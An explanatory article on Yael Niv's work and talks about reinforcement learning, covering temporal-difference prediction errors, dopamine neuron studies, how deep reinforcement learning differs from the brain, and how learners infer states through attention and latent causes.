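# Yael Niv on reinforcement learning in brains and machines

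## Niv's public talks and the basics of reinforcement learning

Yael Niv is a professor of neuroscience and psychology at Princeton University who studies how people and animals learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning and have written many algorithms for it. Much of Niv's research is about whether brains run something like those algorithms, and how brains manage in situations too complicated for the simple versions. Niv took an MA in psychobiology at Tel Aviv University and a PhD at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, doing much of the thesis research at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London, according to the biography accompanying Niv (2020), *Latent causes, prediction errors and the organization of memory*. She came to Princeton for a short postdoc and then joined the faculty.

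The Niv Lab uses behavior, and sometimes neural data, to constrain computational models of how experience changes later choices. According to *Latent cause inference and mental health*, MIT's announcement of a talk Niv gave there in February 2024, the lab builds models less to simulate the brain than to find out which high-level computation it performs, what that computation is for, and in what sense, if any, it is optimal. Newer work applies the same models to depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, schizophrenia and addiction.

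### Talks, interviews and panels

Niv was speaking to AI researchers by 2009, when she gave a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Montreal. In her slides, Niv (2009), *The Neuroscience of Reinforcement Learning*, she wrote that reinforcement learning had revolutionized the study of learning in the brain over the previous 20 years and that few machine-learning researchers knew it. She suggested that they take pride in this and then ask what neuroscience could do for them. Another slide was for people who had come to nap, read email or "smirk at the shoddy state of neuroscience".

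In December 2017 she gave an invited talk at NIPS, the machine-learning conference since renamed NeurIPS. Her thesis, in NeurIPS's abstract of *Learning State Representations*, was that the hardest part of learning is deciding which experiences to treat as the same situation. The podcast TWIML interviewed her after the talk and released the conversation on December 22 as episode 92, *Learning State Representations with Yael Niv* (2017). It covered her experiments and their possible use in machine learning. She made a related case to a general audience in a public lecture in New York, which the Simons Foundation announced as *What Do Animals Really Learn?*

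Two more appearances date from late 2020. On November 10, Cody Kommers released a 59-minute interview with Niv as episode #39 of his podcast, *Cognitive Revolution*. According to his summary, they talked mostly about Niv's background as a computational neuroscientist with a psychological bent, although the episode's title refers to the moral obligations of scientists. They also discussed the best advice on mentoring she had from the theorist Peter Dayan. Kommers had been thinking about Niv because of two of her papers. One argued that research on behavior should come first in the study of the brain. The other, written with Benjamin Hayden, was "The Case Against Economic Values in the Brain". The summary mentions a discussion of how the first came about but nothing further on the second, which is a pity because value is the central quantity in the algorithms Niv works with.

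A month later, on December 12, she spoke at a NeurIPS workshop whose organizers wanted neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers to exchange ideas. The organizers, Chua, Behbahani and colleagues (2020), explained in *Biological and Artificial Reinforcement Learning* that artificial agents still had trouble with changing environments, abstraction and carrying knowledge from one task to another, all of which animals did well. Niv gave the last of the seven invited talks, on latent causes and memory. She also sat on a 75-minute panel with eight others, including Dayan and the computer scientist Doina Precup, and co-authored a shorter talk on how people learn rules from unreliable feedback.

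Niv's one known appearance on Brain Inspired, Paul Middlebrooks's podcast about neuroscience and AI, was in a group discussion. *BI NMA 03* (2021) came out on July 22, 2021 and runs for just over an hour. It was the third of six panels that Middlebrooks made with Neuromatch Academy, an online summer school in computational neuroscience, and it accompanied the course's module on stochastic processes. Neuromatch Academy's *Stochastic Processes Wrap-Up* (2021) lists the panelists as Niv, Konrad Kording, Sam Gershman and Tim Behrens. They discussed their experience with Bayesian inference (updating beliefs by the rules of probability), decision-making, optimal control, reinforcement learning and causality. Brain Inspired published no transcript, and the show notes list topics but not who argued what, so they don't support attributing any particular opinion to Niv.

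Brain Inspired's *BI ViDA Panel Discussion* (2021) is easy to confuse with this episode because it is from the same year and its subject, deep reinforcement learning and dopamine, is closer to Niv's best-known work. Niv is not among its listed speakers, who are Armin Lak, Ashok Litwin-Kumar, Ilana Witten and Ida Momennejad. The panel followed a talk by Matt Botvinick at an online dopamine conference.

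Her recent talks lean toward psychiatry. At the University of Zurich on March 26, 2026, she spoke about how people differ in the way they group experiences, and how those differences may relate to mental illness and to how much patients benefit from cognitive behavioral therapy. Neither the abstract, Niv (2026), *Latent cause inference and mental health*, nor the announcement naming her Women in Learning's 2026 distinguished speaker mentions AI. The talks she aimed at AI researchers therefore date from 2009 to 2020, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use.

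### States, actions, rewards, values and policies

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning problem as a Markov decision process, the starting point of *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020). At each step the learner is in some *state*, a description of its current situation. It takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number, negative for a punishment and often zero), and moves to a new state. The world is described by a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function, which gives the reward. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything from the past that matters for predicting what comes next.

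A *policy* is the rule that says which action to take in each state. The *value* of a state is the total future reward that the learner can expect from there:

V(state) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps after r₁ adds about 0.35 to the value. With γ = 1, delay makes no difference.

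Reward and value often differ. Standing in line for lunch brings no reward, but the place at the front of the line has a high value because of what follows. Value also depends on policy, so a good chess position is worth more to a player who will follow it up well. Algorithms can learn values and use them to choose actions, or they can adjust the policy directly. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, covers these two approaches in separate chapters. Actor-critic methods combine them. The critic learns values, and the actor uses the critic's errors to improve the policy.

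### The temporal-difference error

A learner rarely knows the true values and has to estimate them from experience. Psychologists had a rule for this before computer scientists did. Starkweather and Uchida explain that in the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, an animal learns only when an outcome differs from its prediction. An unexpected reward changes the prediction a lot at first, then less as the prediction improves.

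Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in computer science, kept the idea of learning from errors and applied it at every moment instead of once per trial. The learner moves each prediction toward the prediction it makes one step later. Barto (2007), in *Temporal difference learning*, describes this as supervised learning in which a future prediction serves as the training signal. A diner who smells burning from the kitchen can lower expectations of the meal before the plate arrives. Two equations do the work:

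δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

V(state) ← V(state) + αδ

The first equation gives the reward prediction error, δ (delta). The sum r + γV(next state) is the learner's revised estimate, which adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the new state. Subtracting the old estimate gives δ, a measure of surprise. In a review organized around ten questions about prediction errors, Niv and Schoenbaum define the error as the discrepancy between what the learner expected and what it observed. The second equation moves the old estimate a fraction α (alpha, the learning rate) of the way toward the revised one.

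Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. The light's value, V(cue), starts at 0, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1. The trial ends with the juice, so the state after it has a value of 0. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, so we also hold the value of waiting between trials at 0.

On the first trial, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(cue) rises to 0.1. On the second trial, the error is 0.9, and V(cue) rises to 0.19. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap between V(cue) and 1, so after n trials V(cue) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.65 after ten trials.

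| Trial | V(cue) at the start | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 21 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

On trial 11, no juice arrives with the light, but the light moves the learner from a state worth 0 to one worth 0.65, so the error is 0 + 0.65 − 0 = 0.65. When the juice comes, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.65 = 0.35. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.65 = −0.65, and V(cue) drops to about 0.59. The errors at the light and the juice add up to 1 on every rewarded trial, and as learning goes on, the error shifts from the juice to the light. Neuroscientists also found this shift in recordings from dopamine neurons.

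A higher learning rate speeds this up but makes the estimate more sensitive to each outcome. With α = 0.5, V(cue) reaches 0.75 after two trials, but a single missed reward then cuts it in half.

Applying the rule at every step lets value spread back along a long chain of events, given enough trials. Suppose all values start again at zero and a tone always comes before the light. On the first trial, only the light gains value, rising to 0.1. On the second, passing from the tone to the light produces an error of 0.1, so the tone's value rises to 0.01. On the third, the tone's value rises to 0.028. Juice never directly follows the tone, but the tone gains value because it leads to the light, which already has value.

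The same arithmetic works for choices if the learner stores a value for each action in each state. Murphy covers two standard versions. SARSA updates an action's value using the action the learner takes next. Q-learning uses the best action available next, even when the learner tries something else, so it can learn a good policy while exploring.

### Model-free and model-based learning

The learner in the juice example is *model-free*. It stores one number for the light and has no record of what the light leads to. A *model-based* learner estimates the transition and reward functions from experience, and works out values from them when it needs to choose.

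The difference shows when the world changes. Suppose that after trial 10 the learner sees someone empty the juice bottle. A model-based learner can infer at once that no juice will follow the light, so the light's value falls to 0. A model-free learner still values the light at 0.65, and lowers that value by a tenth of its current level each time the light comes on without juice. After ten such trials the value is still about 0.23. But model-free learning takes almost no computation to look up a stored value, while working through the possible consequences of each action can take a great deal. A model can also be wrong, which makes the plans based on it wrong too.

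Neuroscientists long treated the two as separate systems in the brain, one behind habits and the other behind deliberate choices. By 2020, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 085 Ida Momennejad* (2020), that view was giving way to one in which the two constantly interact and other strategies lie between them. Momennejad has worked on one of these strategies, the successor representation. A learner that uses it stores, for each state, how often it expects to visit every other state, and keeps the rewards in a separate list. It would cope with the empty bottle because it only has to change one entry in the list of rewards. It would do worse if the light began to lead somewhere new, because its stored expectations about visits would be out of date.

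### From a table to a network

All of these examples assume that the learner can keep a table with a row for each state. That works for one light and some juice, but not for camera images or the board game Go, where the learner has never seen most of the states it meets. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network of many layers. The network takes in a description of the state, such as the pixels of an image or the stones on a board, and puts out an estimate of its value, a probability for each action, or both. In many of these systems the prediction error still drives the learning, but the algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, instead of a single table entry. Each weight changes in proportion to the error and to that weight's influence on the estimate. Since all states share the same weights, learning about one state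 changes the estimates for others. This lets the network make a reasonable guess about a state it has never met, but it can also spoil estimates that were already good. According to *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*, the best policy can be read almost directly from a table of values, but values and policy are less closely linked when a network only approximates them.

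DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo illustrates these parts. Abel (2017) recorded an explanation of it by DeepMind's David Silver in notes from the NIPS conference where Niv spoke. A policy network gave a probability for each move, so the program searched only the promising ones. A value network scored positions between −1 and 1, so the program did not have to play each line out to the end. AlphaGo was also model-based in the sense above, because it could use the rules of Go to work out exactly which position each move would produce. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, merged the two networks into one and learned only by playing against itself, starting from random play and using no human games. It surpassed AlphaGo after three days of training.

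## How dopamine teaches the brain and how deep reinforcement learning differs

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to change how other neurons work. The neurons discussed here are in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Many of their fibers end in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. *Reinforcement learning in the brain* (Niv, 2009) describes how recordings from monkeys overturned the dominant view of the early 1990s that dopamine signaled reward itself.

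### Bursts and pauses

The recordings came from Wolfram Schultz's lab. When a monkey got an unexpected sip of juice or morsel of apple, its dopamine neurons fired in a burst. The experimenters then presented a tone or light before every reward. After a number of trials, the neurons fired in a burst at the cue and no longer at the reward. The monkeys hadn't lost interest in the reward, because they now licked and reached as soon as the cue came on. When an expected reward failed to arrive, the neurons paused their firing at the moment it was due.

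Early papers on these results proposed several functions for the different responses. In the mid-1990s several theorists, including Barto and Dayan, recognized the temporal-difference error in the data. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Read Montague published the theory alongside the recordings, which show the same pattern as the juice example.

In the standard account, dopamine neurons receive information about the reward just obtained and the value of the current state, and their firing reflects the prediction error. A burst of firing releases extra dopamine in the striatum, which also receives a description of the situation from the cortex. In the simplest version, connections that were active just before a burst get stronger, and those active before a pause get weaker. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, later work showed that dopamine helps cause these changes. Niv also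 reviews a proposal that maps the actor-critic scheme onto this anatomy. Dopamine from the ventral tegmental area trains predictions in the lower (ventral) striatum, the critic, while dopamine from the substantia nigra trains the policy in the upper (dorsal) striatum, the actor. Brain imaging gave this some support. A prediction-error signal appeared only in the ventral striatum when people passively learned what predicted reward, but in both parts when they had to choose.

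The match is also quantitative. If a learner applies the update rule repeatedly, the latest reward has a weight of α in its prediction, the one before it α(1 − α), and the one before that α(1 − α)². With α = 0.1, those weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. Bayer and Glimcher found that the influence of past rewards on dopamine responses declined exponentially in this way. Other groups found that the burst at a cue grows with the size and probability of the reward it predicts, and shrinks with longer delays before the reward.

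Some findings fit the prediction-error account less well. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing can't fall as far as it can rise, which makes large negative errors hard to read from it. In the studies Niv reviewed, these neurons also didn't seem to signal errors about painful events. It is also unclear which learning algorithm they follow when an animal has a choice. In monkeys choosing between two cues, the burst matched the value of the cue the animal was about to pick, as in SARSA, but in rats it seemed to match the value of the better option, as in Q-learning. Niv notes that the two studies differed in species, brain region, task and amount of training, any of which could explain the disagreement.

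### When, how much and what

Computing an error requires a prediction, and many researchers thought that the ventral striatum supplied it. Takahashi, Langdon, Niv and colleagues tested this in rats in *Temporal Specificity of Reward Prediction Errors Signaled by Putative Dopamine Neurons* (2016). They destroyed part of the ventral striatum in seven rats, on the side of the brain they were recording from, and gave nine others sham surgery. Each rat smelled an odor and then went to one of two wells for sugar water. In some blocks of trials, they changed the delay, so that one well delivered sugar water after half a second and the other after one to seven seconds. In other blocks, they changed the amount, so that one well gave one drop and the other gave two.

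In the sham group, dopamine neurons responded to both kinds of surprise, strongly at the start of a block and less as the rat learned. In the lesioned rats, they still responded to a change in amount but not to a change in timing. The analysis used 30 reward-responsive neurons from the sham group and 31 from the lesioned group.

Not every reward surprised the lesioned rats, as it should have if the ventral striatum had supplied the whole prediction. Losing only the timing should still have left a burst when a reward came early, but the neurons responded as if the reward was expected at any moment. Takahashi and colleagues reproduced most of this with a model that learns how long each state lasts separately from its value. The standard temporal-difference model can't learn the two separately because it attaches a value to each time step after a cue, which makes the timing and size of a reward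 part of the same prediction.

The lesions destroyed only about 57% of the targeted area on average. The rats had also trained extensively beforehand, so the region may do more early in learning. In *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area*, Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023) later argued from further recordings that a single chain of time steps is too simple to explain the predictions, and that the brain makes them along several threads in parallel.

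In 2017, a team including Niv and Geoffrey Schoenbaum tested whether dopamine can teach a link between two events unrelated to reward. Rats first learned that cue A came before cue X, with no food involved. The experimenters then presented A together with a new cue, C, again followed by X. Because A already predicted X, X was no surprise, and rats normally learn little about C. The team had made the dopamine neurons of 18 rats sensitive to light, and they imitated a prediction error by switching on a light for two seconds as X began. For another new cue, D, they did the same but delivered the light two to three minutes after the trial. Then they paired X with sugar pellets for four days and tested C and D alone.

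The rats with light-sensitive neurons checked the food cup more for C than for D. The 19 control rats showed no such difference. The team also paired the pellets with nausea for five of the stimulated rats to make the pellets unappealing. Those rats responded less to C than five other stimulated rats that had been sick at a different time, so they apparently expected pellets in particular from C. A stored value for C would not have dropped, because no rat had experienced C together with either the pellets or the nausea.

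Artificial bursts show what dopamine *can* teach, and these lasted longer than natural ones, so the team also ran the reverse experiment. They silenced the dopamine neurons of 17 rats for 2.5 seconds as one neutral cue gave way to another. After the second cue in each pairing had led to food, these rats spent less time at the food cup in response to the first cue from the silenced pairing than to the first cue from an ordinary pairing. The 24 control rats showed no reliable difference.

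A purely model-free account has trouble explaining this. With no reward and all values at zero, its prediction error is zero throughout the early phase, so there should be no learning for silencing to disrupt. A follow-up, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, found that stimulation could build such a link without making the cue itself rewarding. The theory still includes prediction errors, but these results suggest that the errors can concern what happens next as well as how good it is, and that dopamine helps build a model of the world.

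### How fast to act

Bursts and pauses last a fraction of a second, while the background, or tonic, level of dopamine in the fluid around the neurons changes over minutes. Niv, with Nathaniel Daw, Dayan and others, proposed that this level controls how vigorously the animal acts.

The argument starts from the observation that an agent in the usual models chooses what to do but not how quickly to do it. Acting fast takes effort, but acting slowly uses up time in which the animal could have earned something else. In Niv's example, a rat has been earning four pellets a minute. If it spends five seconds on its next lever press, it gives up the third of a pellet it would have earned in that time at its average rate.

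Suppose an action that takes time τ requires effort C/τ, and the average reward rate is R. The action also forgoes Rτ of reward, so the total loss is C/τ + Rτ, which is lowest when τ = √(C/R). If the reward rate quadruples, the best τ halves. This applies to every action, so an animal in a rich environment should do everything faster, including things unrelated to the reward.

Tonic dopamine could carry R without a separate mechanism. As in the juice example, the errors on a rewarded trial add up to the size of the reward. If dopamine from the bursts leaks out and clears slowly, its level will average those errors over time and so follow the reward rate. The proposal fits the slowness of people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost dopamine neurons, and the faster responding that amphetamine produces. Those effects would also fit a less specific theory in which dopamine simply energizes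 movement, so a sharper test is to measure whether the background level follows the average reward rate.

### Looking forward or looking back

The most direct challenge to the standard account comes from Vijay Namboodiri's lab in San Francisco. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back. When something important happens, the animal searches its memory for what came before. It learns how often the cue preceded the reward, P(cue | reward), and compares that with chance. Bayes' rule then converts it into the forward prediction:

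P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Looking back from rewards to earlier cues could save a lot of work, since rewards are much rarer than cues. In this model, called ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth finding. The model reproduces many of the classic results, so the team designed eleven tests in mice for which the two theories predict different outcomes.

In one test, mice with no experience of the lab got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse, whereas a prediction error should be largest at first, when the drops are least expected. The response was also larger after a longer wait, although on the standard account an early reward should be more surprising. In another test, the team lengthened the delay between a cue and its reward from three seconds to nine. The mice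 adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the cue barely changed, although a more distant reward should be worth less. After the rewards stopped, the cue still triggered dopamine release well after the mice had given up licking.

A Harvard group that included Sam Gershman and Naoshige Uchida replied with an experiment, reported in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025). They trained 30 mice to expect water after odor A, which it followed 75% of the time. One group of mice then began to get extra water without warning on trials that used to be blank. Another group got the same amount of extra water, but always after a new odor, C. The fraction of rewards that odor A preceded fell equally in both groups, so a simple backward-looking measure is the same for both. But licking and the dopamine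 response to odor A both fell in the mice that got unannounced water, while in the mice that got announced water, licking held up and the dopamine response fell much less.

Temporal-difference learning can explain this, but only if the time between trials counts as a state with its own value. Free water that might come at any time raises the value of waiting, so odor A is less of an improvement. When odor C announces the extra water, the water is always a few seconds further off, so it adds less to the value of waiting. Qian and colleagues tried several ways of representing the gap between trials. A model with no states for the gap predicted no change, and a model that timed the gap perfectly predicted about the same drop in both groups. The best model had an early waiting state and a late state in which the next trial might be about to begin, and it assumed the mouse was unsure which state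 it was in.

This accounts for the contingency data well, but if researchers can choose the states after seeing the results, temporal-difference learning becomes hard to refute. The Harvard group partly addressed this problem by training small neural networks on only the odors and rewards, and the networks developed similar states on their own.

The Namboodiri side replied in January 2026, in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, that mice may learn to treat odors A and C as the same kind of cue because both lead to water. A familiar kind of cue would then still precede every reward, which would protect the response to odor A. The idea is plausible, and the Harvard networks did process the two odors almost identically. Settling the point would require an experiment that controls how similar the odors seem to the mice.

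A result from February 2026 is harder to explain with the standard account. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, also from Namboodiri's lab, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave mice the same pairing of a tone and sugar water with different gaps between trials.

| Gap between trials | Pairings before mice showed learning | Total time in gaps |
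|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |

Mice given a tenth as many pairings learned in about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone scaled the same way, appearing after 36 pairings with the 60-second gap and after 3.6 with the 600-second gap. In temporal-difference learning, the modeler picks α, and more pairings in an hour should produce more learning. The modeler could make α grow in proportion to the time between rewards, but the basic theory doesn't require it. In the backward-looking model, the scaling follows from the fact that rewards trigger learning.

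Mouse data from Uchida's group in 2025 and 2026 suggest that dopamine neurons compute the prediction error from the input of one type of striatal neuron, according to The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*. This fits a prediction-error account well, but it is harder to reconcile with the rats that still signaled errors about amount after losing much of the ventral striatum, although those lesions were partial.

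### Where deep reinforcement learning differs

Niv's 2009 review came out four years before DeepMind's first paper on learning Atari games with a deep network, so it contrasts brains with textbook algorithms. An animal's error in judging an interval grows in proportion to the interval, and Niv points out that even a little of this noise ruins the predictions of a simple temporal-difference model. A second contrast is that brains seem to run model-free and model-based learning side by side. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain follows whichever system's predictions are less uncertain. That would explain why a rat's lever pressing is flexible early in training, when the model-free system has little data, and becomes a habit later. The contrasts below come from other researchers.

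The best-known difference is in how the error reaches the connections. In a network with one layer, the value estimate is V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is the activity of an input and each w is a weight. The learning rule changes each weight by αδx. A connection needs only the shared error and its own recent activity for this, and a dopamine burst arriving at active cortical fibers could provide both. If there is another layer in between, the right change for a weight in the lower layer also depends on the weights above it, because they determine how much that connection affected the estimate. Deep learning programs calculate this by backpropagation, passing the error down through the layers so that every weight gets its own correction. Dopamine, however, spreads widely and gives many connections roughly the same signal. Neuroscientists have proposed ways the brain might approximate backpropagation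 but have not agreed on an answer. The Harvard group also trained its networks by backpropagation, so their success shows that a temporal-difference error is enough to produce useful states, but not how the brain would produce them.

Deep networks also reuse their experience heavily, whereas a dopamine burst drives learning about what is happening now. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari system, stored its last million frames of play and learned from random samples of them, because successive frames are so alike that learning from them in order is unstable. Animals also replay experience. During rest and sleep, cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, repeat sequences from recent experience.

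Even with all that reuse, DQN needed about 38 days' worth of play on each game, while the human tester it competed with had practiced for about two hours. The mice above learned what a tone meant in as few as nine pairings, but they had an easier task. They were born with a taste for sugar and working hearing and had one simple fact to learn, while DQN started from random weights and raw pixels. The gap has also narrowed. In 2021 EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it, beat the human benchmark in its median score across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. Standard training methods still have nothing like the spacing rule, because their learning depends on the number of samples and not on how much time passed between rewards.

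A final difference is that the basic algorithm trains everything with a single error, δ, while dopamine signals are more varied. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals reflect past and future rewards over the longest time horizon in the ventral striatum and the shortest in the outer part of the dorsal striatum, as if each region had its own discount factor.

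AI researchers came up with distributional reinforcement learning before neuroscientists did. DeepMind developed it to improve its game-playing agents. The network learns the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. One way to do this is to give different units different biases. If a cue leads to one drop of juice or none, with equal chances, a unit that learns three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones will settle at a prediction of 0.75. At that point a drop gives an error of 0.25, which counts triple, and no drop gives an error of −0.75, so the two balance. A unit with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. Half a drop would then produce a negative error in the first unit and a positive error in the second, while a unit that tracked the average would have no error.

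In 2020 DeepMind researchers and Uchida's lab reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in this way, with each switching from pausing to bursting at its own reward size. More recent work extends the idea to time. Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Neurons Map Future Rewards, Not Just Past Ones* reports that some dopamine neurons specialize in immediate rewards and others in delayed ones, so together they represent both how much reward may come and when.

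## How brains decide what counts as a state, and what AI could take from it

The learning rules described so far all start from a list of states that someone has already drawn up. In the odor experiments, the same rule predicted different dopamine responses depending on how the modelers divided up the time between trials. Mice have to work out for themselves which moments to treat as the same state. Niv's 2017 talk was about this problem, and the NeurIPS abstract gives the example of crossing a street, which in principle should take a reinforcement learner thousands of attempts to master.

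### The right states for crossing a street

Niv (2019) gives numbers for this example in *Learning task-state representations*. Suppose the learner has a single state for standing on the sidewalk. Stepping out gets it home 60% of the time, for a reward of 10, and puts it in the hospital 40% of the time, for a reward of −100. The expected value of going is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, so the best policy is never to step out.

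If the learner splits that state in two, according to whether a car is coming, going has a different value in each. It is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −78 when a car is coming and 10 when the road is clear. The learner then waits for a gap and gets home, although neither the street nor the learning rule has changed. Niv (2017) used the phrase "shallow learning with deep representations" in the abstract of a talk that May.

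Too many states are also a problem. If every pattern of pixels were a separate state, the pedestrian would hardly ever be in the same state twice, and so would have little experience to draw on. The right states also depend on the task. Someone hailing a taxi on the same corner needs to notice the color of the cars and whether a roof light is on, details that someone crossing the street can ignore.

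Rewards and punishments follow actions, so the learner gets no direct feedback that its states are wrong. Niv suggests it could look at how unpredictable the outcomes remain within each state, which entropy measures in bits. If the learner treats being on the sidewalk as one state, the outcome of crossing has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin flip. If it uses two states, depending on whether a car is coming, the entropy is 0 when the road is clear and 0.72 when a car is coming, or 0.36 on average if a car is coming half the time. Nobody has yet established that brains use a measure like this.

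### Learning what to ignore

Niv's lab studied how people narrow down a task by having them choose among three stimuli that varied in color, shape and texture. In each game, only one of these dimensions affected the reward. Choosing the stimulus with the target feature in that dimension, such as a circle, earned a reward 75% of the time, and choosing another stimulus earned one 25% of the time. Participants knew these rules but not which feature was the target. After about 30 trials, the experimenters announced a new game with a new target.

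A learner that treats every combination of color, shape and texture as a separate state has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 values to learn. It updates one value per choice, so in a 30-trial game each value gets about one update. A learner that stores a value for each feature has only nine, and each choice updates three of them, so each gets about ten updates. With ten dimensions of three features each, there would be 59,049 combinations but only 30 features. However, feature values can't fully capture a task in which only green triangles are rewarded, because green circles and red triangles would also gain some value.

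Attention cuts the problem down further. In the model that Niv favors, the value of a stimulus is a weighted sum:

V(stimulus) = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + φ₃w₃

Each w is the learned value of one of the stimulus's features, and each φ (phi) is the share of attention on that feature's dimension. After the outcome, each w changes by αφδ, so the values of features in a dimension that gets little attention hardly change.

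Suppose all values start at 0, α is 0.3, and someone puts 60% of their attention on shape and 20% each on color and pattern. They choose a green striped triangle and get a reward of 1. The value of "triangle" rises to 0.18, while "green" and "striped" each rise to 0.06. A red dotted triangle is now worth 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108, compared with 0.033 if they had spread their attention evenly. This helps if shape determines the reward, but if color does, they have mostly learned about the wrong dimension.

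According to Niv, this attention-weighted model described people's choices better than the two extremes her lab considered, which were a model that learned a separate value for each of the 27 combinations and an ideal Bayesian learner that tracked the exact probability that each of the nine features was the target. Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, measured attention more directly, with eye tracking and brain imaging. Attention affected how people valued the options and how they updated those values. It similarly affected value signals in the prefrontal cortex and prediction errors in the striatum.

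Features with high values, in turn, attract attention. But the model takes the attention weights as an input, and Niv acknowledges that it doesn't explain how feedback changes them from one trial to the next. People may sometimes pick a hypothesis, such as "circles are rewarded", and keep it until it fails too often. *Learning what is relevant for rewards via value-based serial hypothesis testing* found evidence for both this strategy and feature learning in a task where people built their own stimuli.

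### Learning when to start a new state

Attention helps when there is too much information, but sometimes the information that matters can't be observed. A tone may signal danger in one situation but not in another that looks much the same. Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010) proposed in *Context, Learning, and Extinction* that animals explain their experiences by inferring latent causes, hidden situations that tend to produce certain events together, and that each inferred cause serves as a state.

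Before looking at the details of a new trial, the learner assigns these probabilities:

P(existing cause k) = Nₖ / (t + c)

P(new cause) = c / (t + c)

Here t is the number of trials so far, Nₖ is how many of them came from cause k, and c sets how readily the learner expects new causes. Common causes are therefore likely to recur, but the number of possible causes is unlimited. The learner then combines these probabilities with how well each cause predicts the learner's observations.

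The paper sets c to 0.1. After 20 trials from one cause, the prior probability that the next trial comes from a new one is only 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5%, but evidence can outweigh that prior. Suppose a rat gets 20 pairings of a tone and a shock in one box, then hears the tone without shocks in a different box. One explanation is that the old cause produced all the shock-free trials, and another is that a single new cause did. Under the paper's assumptions, the old cause is about 4.5 times as likely after the first shock-free trial. The odds are nearly even after the third, and the new cause is about ten times as likely after the sixth.

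We can see how this changes what happens to the fear by applying the update rule from the juice example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a shock prediction that has reached 1. For simplicity, we assume the two-state learner is in a new state, with a prediction of 0, from the fourth shock-free tone onward.

| Learner | Prediction after training | Prediction after 20 tones without shock | Prediction back in the first box |
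|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Two states | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |

The one-state learner has overwritten its fear. The two-state learner shows less fear at the end of extinction (the shock-free phase), but it changed the old prediction only on the first three trials. Most of its fear therefore returns when the first box makes the old cause likely again.

Real rats behave more like the two-state learner. In a 1979 experiment by Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles, fear returned both when rats went back to the training box and when they went to a third box they had never seen. The model by Gershman and colleagues reproduced both results. It also explains why animals that have heard a tone many times without consequence are slow to learn that it predicts something, and why changing the box between exposure and training weakens this effect. An earlier model by David Redish and colleagues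 had trouble explaining the effect of changing the box because it created new states mainly when outcomes kept falling short of predictions.

A learner that can't infer new causes, which the team simulated by setting c to 0, should lose these effects of context. Rats younger than about 22 days fit this prediction. If they learn a fear and go through extinction before that age, the fear doesn't return in the training box, but it does if extinction comes later. Damage to the hippocampus before training had a similar effect in one experiment, but in two earlier ones, fear still returned after related lesions.

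The theory also suggests a way to change the old memory itself. If extinction looks enough like training, the animal should attribute both to one cause and update the old prediction. Gershman, Niv and colleagues tried this in 2013. Some rats got standard extinction, with no more shocks, while for others the shocks tapered off. The team then measured fear by how much the rats froze at the tone. After standard extinction, fear returned with time or after a reminder shock. After gradual extinction, it didn't increase in either test, even though these rats had received more shocks. Their last shocks were also more recent, which might have made the reminder less surprising, but that can't explain the result of the test without a reminder.

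A meta-analysis of human fear conditioning supports the same idea. People who lost their fear fastest showed more of it later, perhaps because they were quicker to infer a new cause and so left the old memory unchanged. A small prediction error seems to adjust an existing state, while a very large one seems to start a new state. Niv made this the central idea of a 2022 Stanford talk, which had the same title as her 2020 workshop talk, and extended it from learning to the organization of memory.

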